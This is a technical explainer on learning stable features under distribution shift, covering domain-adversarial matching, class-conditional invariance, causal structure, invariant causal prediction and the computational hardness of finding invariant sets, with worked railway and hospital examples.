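Matching can remove the feature that a developer most wants to keep, even when accuracy does not drop. Arjovsky and colleagues argue this with their three-variable example, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ varies more in the second training domain than in the first, so marginal invariance rules it out, although the best prediction of Y from X₁ is the same in both. Every weighted sum of X₁ and X₂ also has a larger variance in the second domain, so exact matching would leave a linear method with only a constant. A nonlinear method could keep the sign of X₁, which is positive half of the time in both domains, but it would lose the size.

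Wu, Guo and colleagues help explain what matching does and does not address by splitting the test risk exactly, with no inequality. They take the best predictor for the training domain given Φ, and show that

test risk = training risk + (effect of the change in P(Y|Φ)) + (effect of the change in P(Φ))

The effects of changes in the feature distribution P(Φ) and the labeling probabilities P(Y|Φ) can be separated by imagining an intermediate domain with the feature distribution of the test domain and the labeling probabilities of the training domain. Domain-adversarial training tries to remove the effect of P(Φ) and ignores the effect of P(Y|Φ). Invariant risk minimization, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose for learning stable features, does the reverse.

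The two earlier examples show how different these effects are. Under log loss, the risk of a predictor based on age rises from 0.55 bits at the first hospital to 0.72 bits at the second. All of the increase comes from the change in P(Φ), because the second hospital has more old patients, who are harder to predict. The predicted probabilities are still correct, and no other predictor based on age would do better. The risk of a predictor based on color rises from 0.47 bits in the first training domain to 3.00 bits in the test domain. This increase is due entirely to the change in P(Y|Φ), which means the predictor now usually assigns a high probability to the wrong label.

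### When matching works

Wu, Guo and colleagues explain why domain-adversarial training succeeds on one standard problem, transferring from MNIST to MNIST-M. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits with the plain background replaced by colored images. A feature that depends on the background has a different distribution in the two datasets, so matching the feature distributions removes it. The digit's shape is the only useful signal the datasets share. Any feature that predicts the training labels and has the same distribution in both datasets must therefore use the shape, which has the same relationship with the label in both.

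They also give a simplified version with two input coordinates. In training, either coordinate predicts the label perfectly, but only the second does so in the test domain. If the first coordinate is always 0 in the test domain, its distribution has changed, so matching rejects it. If it instead covers the same range but its relationship to the label is reversed, each coordinate passes the matching test on its own and has zero training error, so the method has no basis for choosing the second. Matching thus works when the unstable feature's distribution changes and the stable feature's does not.

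*MASH-Bench* (2026), a study of risk classification for mass shootings, reports a case where domain-adversarial training helped but CORAL and reweighting the training examples to resemble the test data did not. Most of the feature values in the test data were "Unknown", so CORAL had little to match except the pattern of unknown values. Domain-adversarial training retained some ability to predict the label, a gain the study describes as modest. According to the study, this method needs only some combination of features that looks alike in both datasets and still carries information about the label.

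These successes depend on unlabeled inputs from the test domain, which can reveal that a feature has changed. A method that compares only the training domains lacks this information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* that such methods can be too conservative, because they discard any feature that varies across the training domains, even if it would be useful in the test domain. Matching one training domain to the test domain can keep more features and perform better, but there are no test labels to show when it fails.

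### Matching features within each class

Requiring P(Φ|Y) to stay fixed avoids the conflict with changing class frequencies. If a feature identifies the class perfectly, its distribution within each class is the same in every domain, whatever the class frequencies are. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls this requirement "generalized label shift". Ordinary label shift requires the inputs within each class to have the same distribution in every domain, which is implausible when one domain has synthetic images and the other has photographs. Generalized label shift requires this only of some feature computed from the inputs, such as the outline of a digit.

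If a feature meets the requirement, the errors of a classifier built on it provably add up, over the two domains, to at most twice its worst error rate on any class in the training domain. This bound does not depend on the class frequencies, and the developer can estimate it from training data alone.

The learner has no test labels, so it cannot compare the features class by class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead repeat two steps during training. They first estimate the ratio of each class's test frequency to its training frequency, using the same reasoning as the method of Lipton and colleagues for label shift. They then weight each training example by its class's ratio and match the distribution of test features to that of the weighted training features. If the class-conditional requirement holds, these two distributions must be equal.

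They tested this on 100 digit tasks with different class frequencies. The weighted version of domain-adversarial training beat the original on all 100, by 6.55% on average, and the gains were larger where the class frequencies differed more. In another experiment, they kept only 30% of the training examples from half of the digit classes, and domain-adversarial training reached 83.2% accuracy. When they gave the matching step the true class weights and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 94.4%. This is more direct evidence that mismatched class frequencies cause the harm than Zhao and colleagues' falling accuracy curves are. The accuracies are somewhat optimistic for all methods, since each is the best the model reached during training, and a user without test labels would not know when to stop.

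On the original datasets, where the classes are more balanced, the average gains over domain-adversarial training were between 1.2 and 2.7 percentage points. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) later relaxed one of the method's assumptions, extending the error bounds to cases where some classes appear in only one of the two domains.

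Weighting corrects the class frequencies but cannot by itself prevent reversed labels. In the interval example, both classes are equally common, so all the weights are 1, and the weighted features match perfectly even though every test prediction is wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted matching is enough if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains. The second condition fails in the interval example, and checking it would require test labels.

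### Using several labeled domains

With several labeled training domains, a learner can compare P(Φ|Y), the distribution of the features within each class, across those domains. Wu, Chen and colleagues study "conditionally invariant components", features for which this distribution is the same in all of the training domains and in the test domain. To find them, a method minimizes the average training error while penalizing differences between the training domains within each class. It still has to be assumed that the distribution will be the same in the test domain. Wu, Chen and colleagues show that, in one theoretical model, the number of training domains must grow roughly in proportion to the number of directions in which the features can vary between domains.

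Because these features may be few, Wu, Chen and colleagues also use them to make marginal matching safer. Their method, JointDIP, looks for new features whose joint distribution with those already found is the same in the training and test domains. In the two-bit example, color passes the ordinary matching test because it equals 1 half the time in every domain. But if the learner has already found shape, JointDIP would reject color because the joint distribution of color and shape changes: they agree 70% of the time in the first training domain and 30% of the time in the test domain.

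The same components can help detect a failing classifier without test labels. Suppose h is any classifier and h_inv is one built on conditionally invariant components, and the class frequencies have not changed. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that

ε_T(h) ≥ ε_S(h) + (rise in disagreement between h and h_inv) − 2 ε_S(h_inv)

where the rise is measured from the training domain to the test domain. For the two-bit example, let h follow color and h_inv follow shape. They disagree on 30% of inputs in the first training domain and 70% in the test domain. The bound is 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0, which says nothing about the true test error of 90%. If shape agreed with the label 95% of the time instead of 75%, the disagreement would rise from 14% to 86%, and the bound would be 0.72. The check is therefore useful only when h_inv is already accurate.

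Class-conditional invariance is flawed too, because it can reject stable features, as the age example showed. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version of this for domains that differ only in P(X), where the label is a function of the input with some random flips. The full input is stable, but for almost any pair of input distributions, no informative feature has the same distribution within each class. The result depends on the random flips, because without them the function that determines the label would have the same distribution within each class, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out. The choice between the requirements thus matters most when the input leaves some doubt about the label.

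### Which requirement fits which problem

Wang and Veitch argue that the right requirement depends on what causes what. They begin with a "spurious factor" that affects the input and is associated with the label but does not cause the label. In one of their examples, a model screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at several clinics. Room lighting affects the photograph but not the disease. Lighting and disease might still be associated if, for example, staff more often leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight, and the strength of this association can vary between clinics.

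An ideal feature, such as whether the retina has damaged blood vessels, would not change if someone altered only the spurious factor. Nobody can check this directly when the spurious factor is unknown, so Wang and Veitch ask what such a feature would look like in data from several domains. They assume that an unobserved common cause links the spurious factor to the label, and that only the distribution of this common cause changes between domains. They prove that only three families of causal structure are then possible, and that each implies a different requirement for the feature.

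| Causal structure | Example | What the ideal feature satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input ("anti-causal") | Eye disease and retinal photographs | P(Φ\|Y) fixed |
| The input affects the label, and a hidden factor affects both the label and the spurious factor ("confounded outcome") | The text of a product review and whether readers find it helpful | P(Φ) fixed |
| The input includes causes of the label and possibly its effects ("confounded descendant") | Medical tests and a disease | P(Y\|Φ) fixed |

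In the review example, the spurious factor is how upbeat the writer is. Upbeat people may be more likely to write in a certain tone and to rate reviews as helpful, and they may be more common among readers of book reviews than of electronics reviews. The example assumes that text features that do not depend on mood have the same distribution for both products. This is a strong assumption, since book and electronics reviews differ in many ways besides mood.

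An ideal feature must meet the requirement for its causal structure, but other features may meet it too, as color does with marginal invariance. Enforcing the wrong requirement is worse, because it can exclude the ideal feature and make the model rely more on the spurious factor.

Finding the ideal feature also does not guarantee good predictions in a new domain. In the confounded-descendant case, it does mean the same predictor is optimal in every domain. In the anti-causal case, a predictor's risk changes only because the class frequencies change, so the predictor remains nearly optimal if they change little. If the developer can estimate the new frequencies, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities, as with the blood test. In the confounded-outcome case, the only one where marginal invariance is the right requirement, Wang and Veitch find no guarantee without further assumptions, because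 the hidden factor can change how the label depends on the input even after the model stops using the spurious factor.

If a developer reweights the examples so that every domain has the same class frequencies, a feature with class-conditional invariance also becomes stable in the reweighted data. Wang and Veitch observe that people who use invariant risk minimization often rebalance the classes this way without reporting it. They regard this as changing the assumed causal structure, because it makes a method designed for the confounded-descendant case suitable for anti-causal problems.

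Wang and Veitch also argue that most common benchmarks are anti-causal, which under their theory explains why Tachet des Combes and colleagues did better by matching features within classes than by matching them overall. The results are consistent with this explanation, but all of the tasks were image classification, so the experiments could not show whether the ranking of the two methods would reverse under a different causal structure.

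## Why would a feature's link to the label stay the same?

The definition of a stable feature doesn't guarantee that a useful one exists, but causality gives the main reason to expect one. If two domains differ in how some variables arise but share the process that produces the label, the label should depend on its causes in the same way in both. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this idea in a method for discovering causes, and much of the later work on stable features starts from it.

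### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose a railway wants to predict whether a train will be late. Ice on the tracks delays trains, and late trains leave crowds on the platform, so the graph is

ice → late → crowd

Ice is a direct cause of the label, lateness, and the crowd is an effect of lateness. The night's temperature would be an indirect cause, because it affects lateness only through ice. The descendants of a variable are its effects, their effects, and so on.

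A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term U that stands for everything else:

ice := U₁
late := f(ice, U₂)
crowd := g(late, U₃)

The sign := means the right side produces the left side. The noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes.

An intervention replaces one of these equations. Heating the tracks replaces the equation for ice with ice := 0. Moving to a colder region is a milder intervention, since ice is still random there but more common. We can treat each domain as the result of one or more interventions and represent the domain in the graph as a node E, with arrows to the variables whose equations change. These interventions don't have to be deliberate. Peters and colleagues are mainly interested in domains that differ for unknown and uncontrolled reasons.

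The modularity assumption is that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. Haavelmo discussed the idea in economics in 1944, and some authors call it "autonomy". We need only part of this assumption for stability, namely that the label's own equation and the distribution of its noise are the same in every domain.

It follows that the direct causes, taken together, are stable. Write the label's equation as Y := f(C, U), where C stands for all of the direct causes. Because U is independent of C, knowing that C = c tells us nothing about U, and so

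P(Y = y | C = c) = P(f(c, U) = y)

The right side depends only on f and the distribution of U, which are the same in every domain. A domain can therefore change how often each value of C occurs, but not how likely each label is once C is known.

Modularity is an assumption about the world, and it can be false. A railway in a cold region might allow extra time in its winter timetable, so the same ice causes fewer late arrivals. The label's equation would then differ between regions even though the only obvious difference is the weather.

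Some real data fit the assumption. In gene-knockout experiments that Peters and colleagues analyzed, one gene's activity varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes. But given the activity of a second gene, the distribution of the first gene's activity did not differ significantly between the altered and unaltered samples. Peters and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, alongside pairs whose conditional distribution did change, so it is not evidence that such relationships are common.

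### What each intervention changes

Suppose one station has ice on half of all days. When there is ice, 30% of trains are late; otherwise, 10% are. The platform is crowded for 80% of late trains and 10% of punctual ones. Three other stations each differ from the first in a single equation. One is colder, with ice on 90% of days. Another is busier, with a crowded platform for 40% of punctual trains. The third is modernized, with better trains that halve the chance of a delay whatever the weather.

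| Station | Equation changed | P(late \| ice) | P(late \| crowd) | P(late \| ice and crowd) | P(crowd \| punctual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Colder | Ice | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Busier | Crowd | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Modernized | Late | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

If ice becomes more common, P(late|ice) stays the same but P(late|crowd) rises, because more trains are late overall and a crowd is therefore stronger evidence of a delay. P(late|ice and crowd) also stays the same, at 0.77, because the frequency of ice doesn't matter once we know there is ice. A change in how crowds arise affects only the probabilities that involve the crowd. Better trains change the equation for the label, and therefore every probability of lateness in the table.

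Colored MNIST has the same graph, with the digit's shape in place of ice and its color in place of the crowd. Only the equation for color changes across its domains, so shape is a stable feature.

### Which sets of variables are stable

The direct causes are rarely the only stable set. If we know whether there is ice, also knowing the temperature doesn't help us predict whether the train will be late, so ice and temperature together are as stable as ice alone. Likewise, once we know all of the direct causes, any other variable that is not a descendant of the label adds no information about the label, so including it keeps the set stable.

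Patel proves that, under modularity and two conditions on the domains, a set of variables is stable if and only if it contains all the direct causes of Y and no descendant of Y. The direct causes are therefore the smallest stable set. Patel checked the theorem in simulations with eight variables, three of them direct causes. Between 92% and 100% of the sets made by adding a non-descendant of Y to the direct causes passed a test of stability, as the theorem predicts.

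The first condition, descendant activation, is that P(Y|S) differs between at least two domains for every set S that contains a descendant of Y. For this to hold, an equation on the path from the label to each descendant generally has to change in some domain. The original and colder stations fail the condition because P(late|ice and crowd) is the same at both. Someone with data from only these stations could not tell from stability that the crowd is an effect. They could tell if they also had data from the busier station, where P(late|ice and crowd) changes to 0.46.

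Parent activation requires that sets leaving out a direct cause also be unstable. It fails if the domains never vary a cause. This happens in the two-bit example, where a constant is stable, so the smallest stable set is empty. The original and busier stations have the same problem, since 20% of trains are late at both.

Parent activation can also fail when the causes do vary. If heavy snow already delays nearly every train, a change in the amount of ice will hardly affect the delays. Patel simulated cases where the condition held, barely held and failed. The overlap between the estimated and true causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 to 0.03. When the condition failed, the procedure usually returned almost no variables, which is a safer error than returning the wrong ones.

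Patel suggests that parent activation holds if, for each direct cause, some domain changes its distribution given the other direct causes, and the changes do not cancel out. This is not quite enough when the data include indirect causes. Suppose two stations differ only in how cold the nights are, and ice forms at the same temperatures at both. Ice is more common at the colder station, but P(late|temperature) is the same at both, so the set containing only temperature is stable even though it leaves out ice. To rule this out, some domain has to change how ice forms at a given temperature, for example by heating the tracks. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020) gives a lemma of this kind, which states that a direct cause that some domain intervenes on belongs to every set whose stability the graph guarantees.

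The two conditions nearly assume the conclusion, since each states that certain sets of variables are unstable. The theorem is still useful for separating two things that must show up in the domains, but nobody can confirm from data alone that changes never cancel out. Peters and colleagues are more cautious, and their method reports only the variables in every set that passes a stability test.

### Stable features that are not causes

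A stable feature need not be a cause of the label. In the railway example, the crowd is not a cause, yet it belongs to a set of features that is stable across the original and colder stations. A proof in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) nevertheless assumes that a feature with an unchanging relationship to the label would be "invariant and hence causal".

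By Bayes' rule, an effect of the label is stable on its own if the way it arises and the frequency of each label are the same in every domain. If label frequencies differ only because the label's direct causes are more common in some domains than in others, the effect is still stable when combined with those causes.

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) uses this fact to define a set called the stable blanket. We start with all the variables and remove every direct effect of the label that is intervened on in some domain, along with the descendants of those effects. We then drop any variable that adds no information about the label. This leaves the label's direct causes, its remaining direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group helps us interpret the effects. For instance, if a football match can also fill the platform, it is useful to know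 whether there was one.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, prove that the best predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as accurate as the best one based on the direct causes, in every domain the allowed interventions can produce. They tested the idea in a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which a colored light shines on sensors at three positions. The label was a binary variable computed from the infrared sensor at the first position, and the interventions altered the sensors at the third.

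A method given data from three domains but no causal graph selected the light's color settings and the two sensors at the second position. It predicted the label better than a predictor that used only the color settings, although these two sensors do not cause the label. Kühne and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as background lighting, affects all the sensors. A hidden common cause can therefore make a feature both useful and stable. The predictor that used every sensor did worst when large interventions were allowed.

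The additional accuracy requires assuming that no future domain will change how those effects arise. Kühne and colleagues warn that a set of features can be stable in the training domains and unstable later. One reason is that people may respond to the predictor itself. In their example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and its color. A customer who adds safety features lowers both the premium and the risk of a claim, but one who chooses a different color lowers only the premium. Predicting from all of the label's direct causes is safer, because under the model their relationship with the label can change only if the label's own equation changes.

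In many image problems, however, the input contains no direct causes of the label. In Wang and Veitch's retinal example, the disease causes the photograph, so the argument from direct causes does not apply. Wang and Veitch point out that earlier causal accounts allow domains to result from interventions on any variable except the label. Few features are stable across so many possible domains, and the best stable predictor uses only the label's direct causes, so these accounts exclude problems where the label causes the input.

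The direction of causation between a photograph and its label Y can depend on what we count as the label. The animal in front of the camera is a cause of the photograph, while the word an annotator types after looking at the photograph is an effect of it.

### Causes that appear unstable

A direct cause can fail a stability test even though its effect on the label never changes. The simplest reason is that the set is missing another direct cause, as when sun was unstable without water in the plant example. Peters and colleagues note that replacing a direct cause with an indirect one can have the same result.

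Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. Suppose half of the patients at each of two hospitals have a severe form of a disease, and nobody records which ones. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. The first hospital gives it to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and 58% of its treated patients recover, compared with 72% of its untreated patients. The second hospital gives it to 80% of all patients regardless of severity, and the figures are 70% and 60%. The drug works equally well at both hospitals, yet P(recovery|drug) differs, and at the first hospital the drug appears harmful.

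Severity and treatment together would be a stable feature if the hospitals recorded severity. Without severity, no feature is stable. Even a constant feature is unstable, because 65% of all patients recover at the first hospital and 68% at the second. A feature can also be stable but misleading about whether the drug helps. P(recovery|drug) would be one if the second hospital copied the first one's prescribing habits, since it would then be 58% at both.

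The hospitals differ only in how they prescribe, so the equation for recovery is the same in both. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, shows that keeping the label's equation unchanged is not enough for stability when there are hidden variables. Xiang's main results also require that the domains not alter the label's "district", the variables connected to it by a chain of hidden common causes. Prescribing is in the district of recovery because severity, which is hidden, affects both. Xiang weakens this requirement for some graphs, but others have no stable set. A change in the hidden variable, such as one hospital having more severe patients, can also make a cause look unstable. Peters and colleagues assume that such changes do not occur.

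Selection can have a similar effect when the data leave out some cases for reasons related to the label. If one station logs every late train but only half of the punctual ones, 46% of the trains it logs on icy days will be late, although the true figure is 30%. Selection based only on ice would change the number of icy days in the records but not the share of late trains on those days.

A different labeling rule changes the equation that determines the label. If one railway counts a train as late after five minutes and another after fifteen, the link between lateness and even a complete set of its causes will differ between them. Peters and colleagues say that, in many applications, one can check whether the label was intervened on in any of the domains. For labels that people assign, this would mean comparing the definitions or instructions they used.

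### Is invariance a sign of objective fact?

The causal argument explains why some relationships are stable. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a separate, larger claim in *Invariances* (2001), where he defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, for example, an object's length depends on how fast the observer is moving relative to it, but the space-time interval between two events is the same for all observers. Nozick thought invariance also explains why people can reach an objective fact from different angles, agree on it, and regard it as independent of what anyone believes.

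In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) applies this account to machine learning and treats each training domain as the result of one admissible transformation. If a large body of text repeatedly stated that Berlin is the capital of France, a model trained on it would assign the statement a high probability. People would still reject it, because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers all contradict it. Lopez-Paz concludes that we should judge a statement by whether it holds across such sources, not by its probability in any one of them.

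This is a good reason to distrust a pattern that appears in only one source, but an unstable relationship can still be real. In the two-bit example, color and label are linked within a training domain, and the mistake is to assume that the link holds elsewhere. Stability also does not identify the mechanism behind a relationship, since a stable feature can be an effect of the label or even a constant.

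Lopez-Paz's main statistical illustration is the three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues. In this example, the domains change the amount of noise in Y's own equation, which violates modularity. As a result, the full distribution of Y given X₁ changes across domains, although its average stays the same. Whether the relationship counts as invariant therefore depends on which aspect of it we compare.

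Whether the link stays the same also depends on which changes we consider. Nozick held that nobody can know in advance which transformations are admissible, and that scientists discover them gradually along with the facts. Lopez-Paz acknowledges the same difficulty in machine learning, where a learner is trained on only some of the possible domains. A relationship that holds in all of those training domains may still fail in the next one. Nozick's example is Newtonian physics, which is false but predicts well wherever its results are close to those of relativity.

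## How are stable features found among measured variables?

When the input is a table of measured variables, a learner can search for stable features by checking sets of columns. With p variables there are 2^p sets, including the empty set, which represents a constant feature. Peters and colleagues developed a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP) that uses this search to identify causes of the label. If no domain changes the label's equation, the label's direct causes form a stable set, so an unstable set cannot be the full set of direct causes.

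### Invariant causal prediction

ICP has four steps:

1. For each set of variables, fit a model that predicts the label from that set.
2. Test whether the relationship is the same in every domain.
3. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
4. Report the variables that belong to every set kept.

In the railway example, lateness is the label, and ice and crowds are the measured variables. Suppose we have so much data from the original stations, which are colder and busier, that the tests make no mistakes.

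| Set | Probability compared | Original | Colder | Busier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | P(late) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Reject |
| Ice | P(late \| ice) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Keep |
| Crowd | P(late \| crowd) | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.33 | Reject |
| Ice and crowd | P(late \| ice and crowd) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.46 | Reject |

P(late) on days without ice is also the same everywhere, at 0.10. ICP keeps only the set containing ice, so it reports ice.

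Adding the night's temperature gives ICP a third variable. Temperature alone is also stable if no station changes how ice forms, and so are temperature and ice together. ICP then keeps three sets (ice, temperature, and both). No variable is in all three, so it reports nothing. With data from a fourth station that heats its tracks, ICP would reject temperature alone. Both remaining sets contain ice, so it would report ice.

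With limited data, the result depends on the test used in step 2. Peters and colleagues propose two tests for linear relationships. The first fits a regression to all domains except one and checks whether its errors in the omitted domain are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) have the same mean and variance in each domain as in the other domains.

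The faster test can miss a real change. In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) describe two domains in which X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. The noise is large in the first domain and small in the second, so the best linear prediction of Y from X₂ alone multiplies X₂ by 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. With equal amounts of data, the pooled regression uses 0.5, and its residuals happen to have the same distribution in both domains. ICP therefore accepts X₂ alone as well as X₁ alone, and because these two sets share no variable, it reports none. The slower test would detect the change, because a regression fitted in either domain predicts poorly in the other.

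Classification needs other tests. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) extends ICP to labels that are categories, counts or survival times. For a label with two classes, the method fits one model to predict the label from a set of variables and another to predict the domain from the same set. If the set is stable, the errors of the two models should be uncorrelated. In 500 simulated observations of a label, one cause and one effect, the cause and effect together predicted the label best, but only the cause passed the test.

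### The guarantee, and why the answer is often empty

Let S* be the set of direct causes and Ŝ the set that ICP reports. If the test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most α, Peters and colleagues prove that

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

With α at the usual 5%, ICP has at most a 5% chance of reporting any variable that is not a direct cause. ICP reports only variables that belong to every set it keeps, so if it keeps S*, the set of direct causes, it reports only direct causes. It rejects S* with probability at most α. Errors on the other sets don't affect this bound, so it needs no correction for the number of sets tested.

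The guarantee still holds if the developer merges domains, although merging hides differences that could have exposed unstable sets. It also holds if the developer splits one domain's data by something that the label does not affect, such as an earlier date, but it can fail if the split depends on the label or one of its effects.

An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, and ICP often gives one. This always happens in large samples if the label's distribution is the same in every domain, as it is when there is only one domain, because the empty set is then stable. It also happens when two stable sets have no variable in common, as with ice and temperature. Peters and colleagues show that an empty answer is ruled out in linear models if the domains include a separate intervention on every variable except the label. For some causal graphs, a single intervention on the right cause is enough.

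Too little data has the same effect, because the test then fails to reject unstable sets. Patel simulated 1,000 variables, four of them direct causes, and used a preliminary screen to reduce them to ten. With 500 samples, the test kept an average of 25 of the 210 possible sets of four variables and 0.8 of the ten single variables, and no variable appeared in every set it kept. With 2,000 samples, it kept only four sets of four and no single variables, and the overlap between the reported and true causes rose from 0 to 0.41.

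The set of features ICP returns can also be unstable, which matters when building a classifier for a new domain. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, X₁ and X₃ cause the label, and X₂ causes X₃. The domains change only X₁ and X₂. Every stable set contains X₁ and at least one of X₂ and X₃, so ICP returns only X₁, which is a cause of the label but is not stable on its own.

### Replacing the tests with a penalty

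Other methods return one stable set instead of an intersection. Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for coefficients β that predict well and are optimal in every domain at once. When a regression is optimal in a domain, its residuals are uncorrelated with each variable it uses. EILLS therefore minimizes

(pooled squared error) + γ · Σⱼ averageₑ ( Eₑ[ Xⱼ (Y − βᵀX) ] )²

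where the sum covers only the variables with nonzero coefficients and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the same β is the least-squares solution for those variables in every domain. When several sets meet this condition, the squared-error term favors the most predictive one.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which EILLS and ICP produce different results. The label is 2X₁ + X₂ plus noise, X₃ is an effect of the label, and X₄ is unrelated to everything else. The two domains differ only in how strongly the label affects X₃. All eight sets of variables without X₃ are stable, including the empty set, so ICP selects no variables. Given enough data, EILLS finds the coefficients 2 and 1 for X₁ and X₂.

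EILLS needs stronger assumptions to do this. The label must be a linear function of some set of variables plus noise, with the same coefficients in every domain and noise that is uncorrelated with those variables. Other variables may help predict the noise, as effects of the label usually do. For the method to detect them, the least-squares coefficients for every set containing such a variable must differ between at least two domains.

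When the domains are too similar, ICP reports fewer variables, but EILLS may include an effect of the label. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which the best coefficient for predicting the label from one of its effects is 0.5 in both domains, although the mean squared error is 1 in one domain and 1.5 in the other. EILLS does not compare the errors, and it frequently selected the effect in simulations of slightly perturbed versions of this case with 500 examples per domain.

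### Why the search is hard

Both ICP and the exact version of EILLS search through sets of variables, and the number of sets doubles with each variable added. Gu and colleagues studied whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. In their simplified problem, there are two domains, and the algorithm is given the exact covariances among all the variables and the label. It only has to decide whether some non-empty set of variables has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both domains. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

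The proof translates 3SAT, a known hard problem, into a search for a stable set. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. A clause with three different variables can be satisfied in seven ways. Gu and colleagues create one measured variable for each way of satisfying each clause, plus one extra variable. They choose the covariances in the first domain so that every coefficient is 1. In the second domain, the coefficients of a set are all 1 only if the set contains the extra variable and exactly one variable per clause, and these variables represent choices that don't contradict one another. A non-empty stable set therefore exists exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

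More data would not remove this difficulty, since the algorithm already has the exact covariances. The problem also stays hard when there is at most one non-empty stable set, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many to choose between. Gu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a roughly accurate version of the stable predictor unless P = NP. In ordinary regression, by contrast, a fast method called the lasso predicts reasonably well, even though choosing the best small set of variables is NP-hard there too.

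These are worst-case results and do not imply that a typical dataset is hard. Ten variables have only 1,024 subsets, which a computer can check one by one, but 50 have about 10¹⁵. Developers with many variables can limit the size of the subsets they check, as Peters and colleagues suggest, or first screen out variables that do not seem to predict the label. Screening can discard a cause, and no later step can recover it. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 variables, the screen kept 84% of the direct causes at the largest sample size.

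### Moving between accuracy and stability

Gu and colleagues propose a method that is fast under additional assumptions and also lets the developer choose how strongly to avoid unstable features. It minimizes

R(β) + γ · Σⱼ w(j) |βⱼ|

where R(β) is half the mean squared error on the pooled data. The weight w(j) measures how much the relationship between Xⱼ and the label varies. In the simplest version, the method finds the best coefficient bⱼᵉ for predicting the label from Xⱼ alone in each domain e, and the best coefficient bⱼ for the pooled data. The weight is then

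w(j) = √( averageₑ Eₑ[Xⱼ²] (bⱼᵉ − bⱼ)² )

This is a weighted version of the lasso's L1 penalty, which shrinks coefficients and can set them to exactly zero.

In the two-bit example, the best coefficient for shape is 0.5 in both training domains, so its weight is 0. The best coefficient for color is 0.8 in one domain and 0.6 in the other. Both differ by 0.1 from the pooled coefficient of 0.7, so the weight for color is 0.1. The solution changes with γ as follows.

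| γ | Shape coefficient | Color coefficient | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| 2.6 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.256 | 0.620 |
| 5.25 or more | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

At γ = 0, the method is ordinary least squares, the most predictive linear solution for the training data. At γ = 5.25, it gives the stable solution, which ignores color. An intermediate value gives the lowest worst-case loss if the covariance between each variable and the label can change by at most γ·w(j) from its training average. The method therefore protects most against changes in the features that varied in training.

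The simplest version is guaranteed to reach the stable solution only if the direct causes are uncorrelated in every domain. Otherwise a direct cause can appear unstable when considered alone, as sun did in the plant example, and the method penalizes it. Gu and colleagues also define weights based on sets of up to k variables. A larger k handles more complicated relationships between the causes but takes more computation. If k is as large as the number of variables, the method needs no stronger assumptions than EILLS, but it loses its speed advantage.

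### Searching without checking every set

Zhang and colleagues keep the exact search but try to avoid checking most of the sets. Their notion of invariance requires both the least-squares coefficients and the mean squared error to be the same in every domain. This is weaker than full stability in general, but equivalent to it if the label is normally distributed given the features, with a linear mean and constant variance. They give each set S a score that is zero when the set meets the requirement:

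I(S) = Σ over pairs of domains (e, f) of ω_ef [ ‖βᵉ − βᶠ‖² + ρ (νᵉ − νᶠ)² ]

Here βᵉ and νᵉ are the coefficients and mean squared error in domain e, ω_ef is a weight based on sample sizes, and ρ sets the importance of equal errors. The error term distinguishes the two domains in the case where EILLS often selected an effect.

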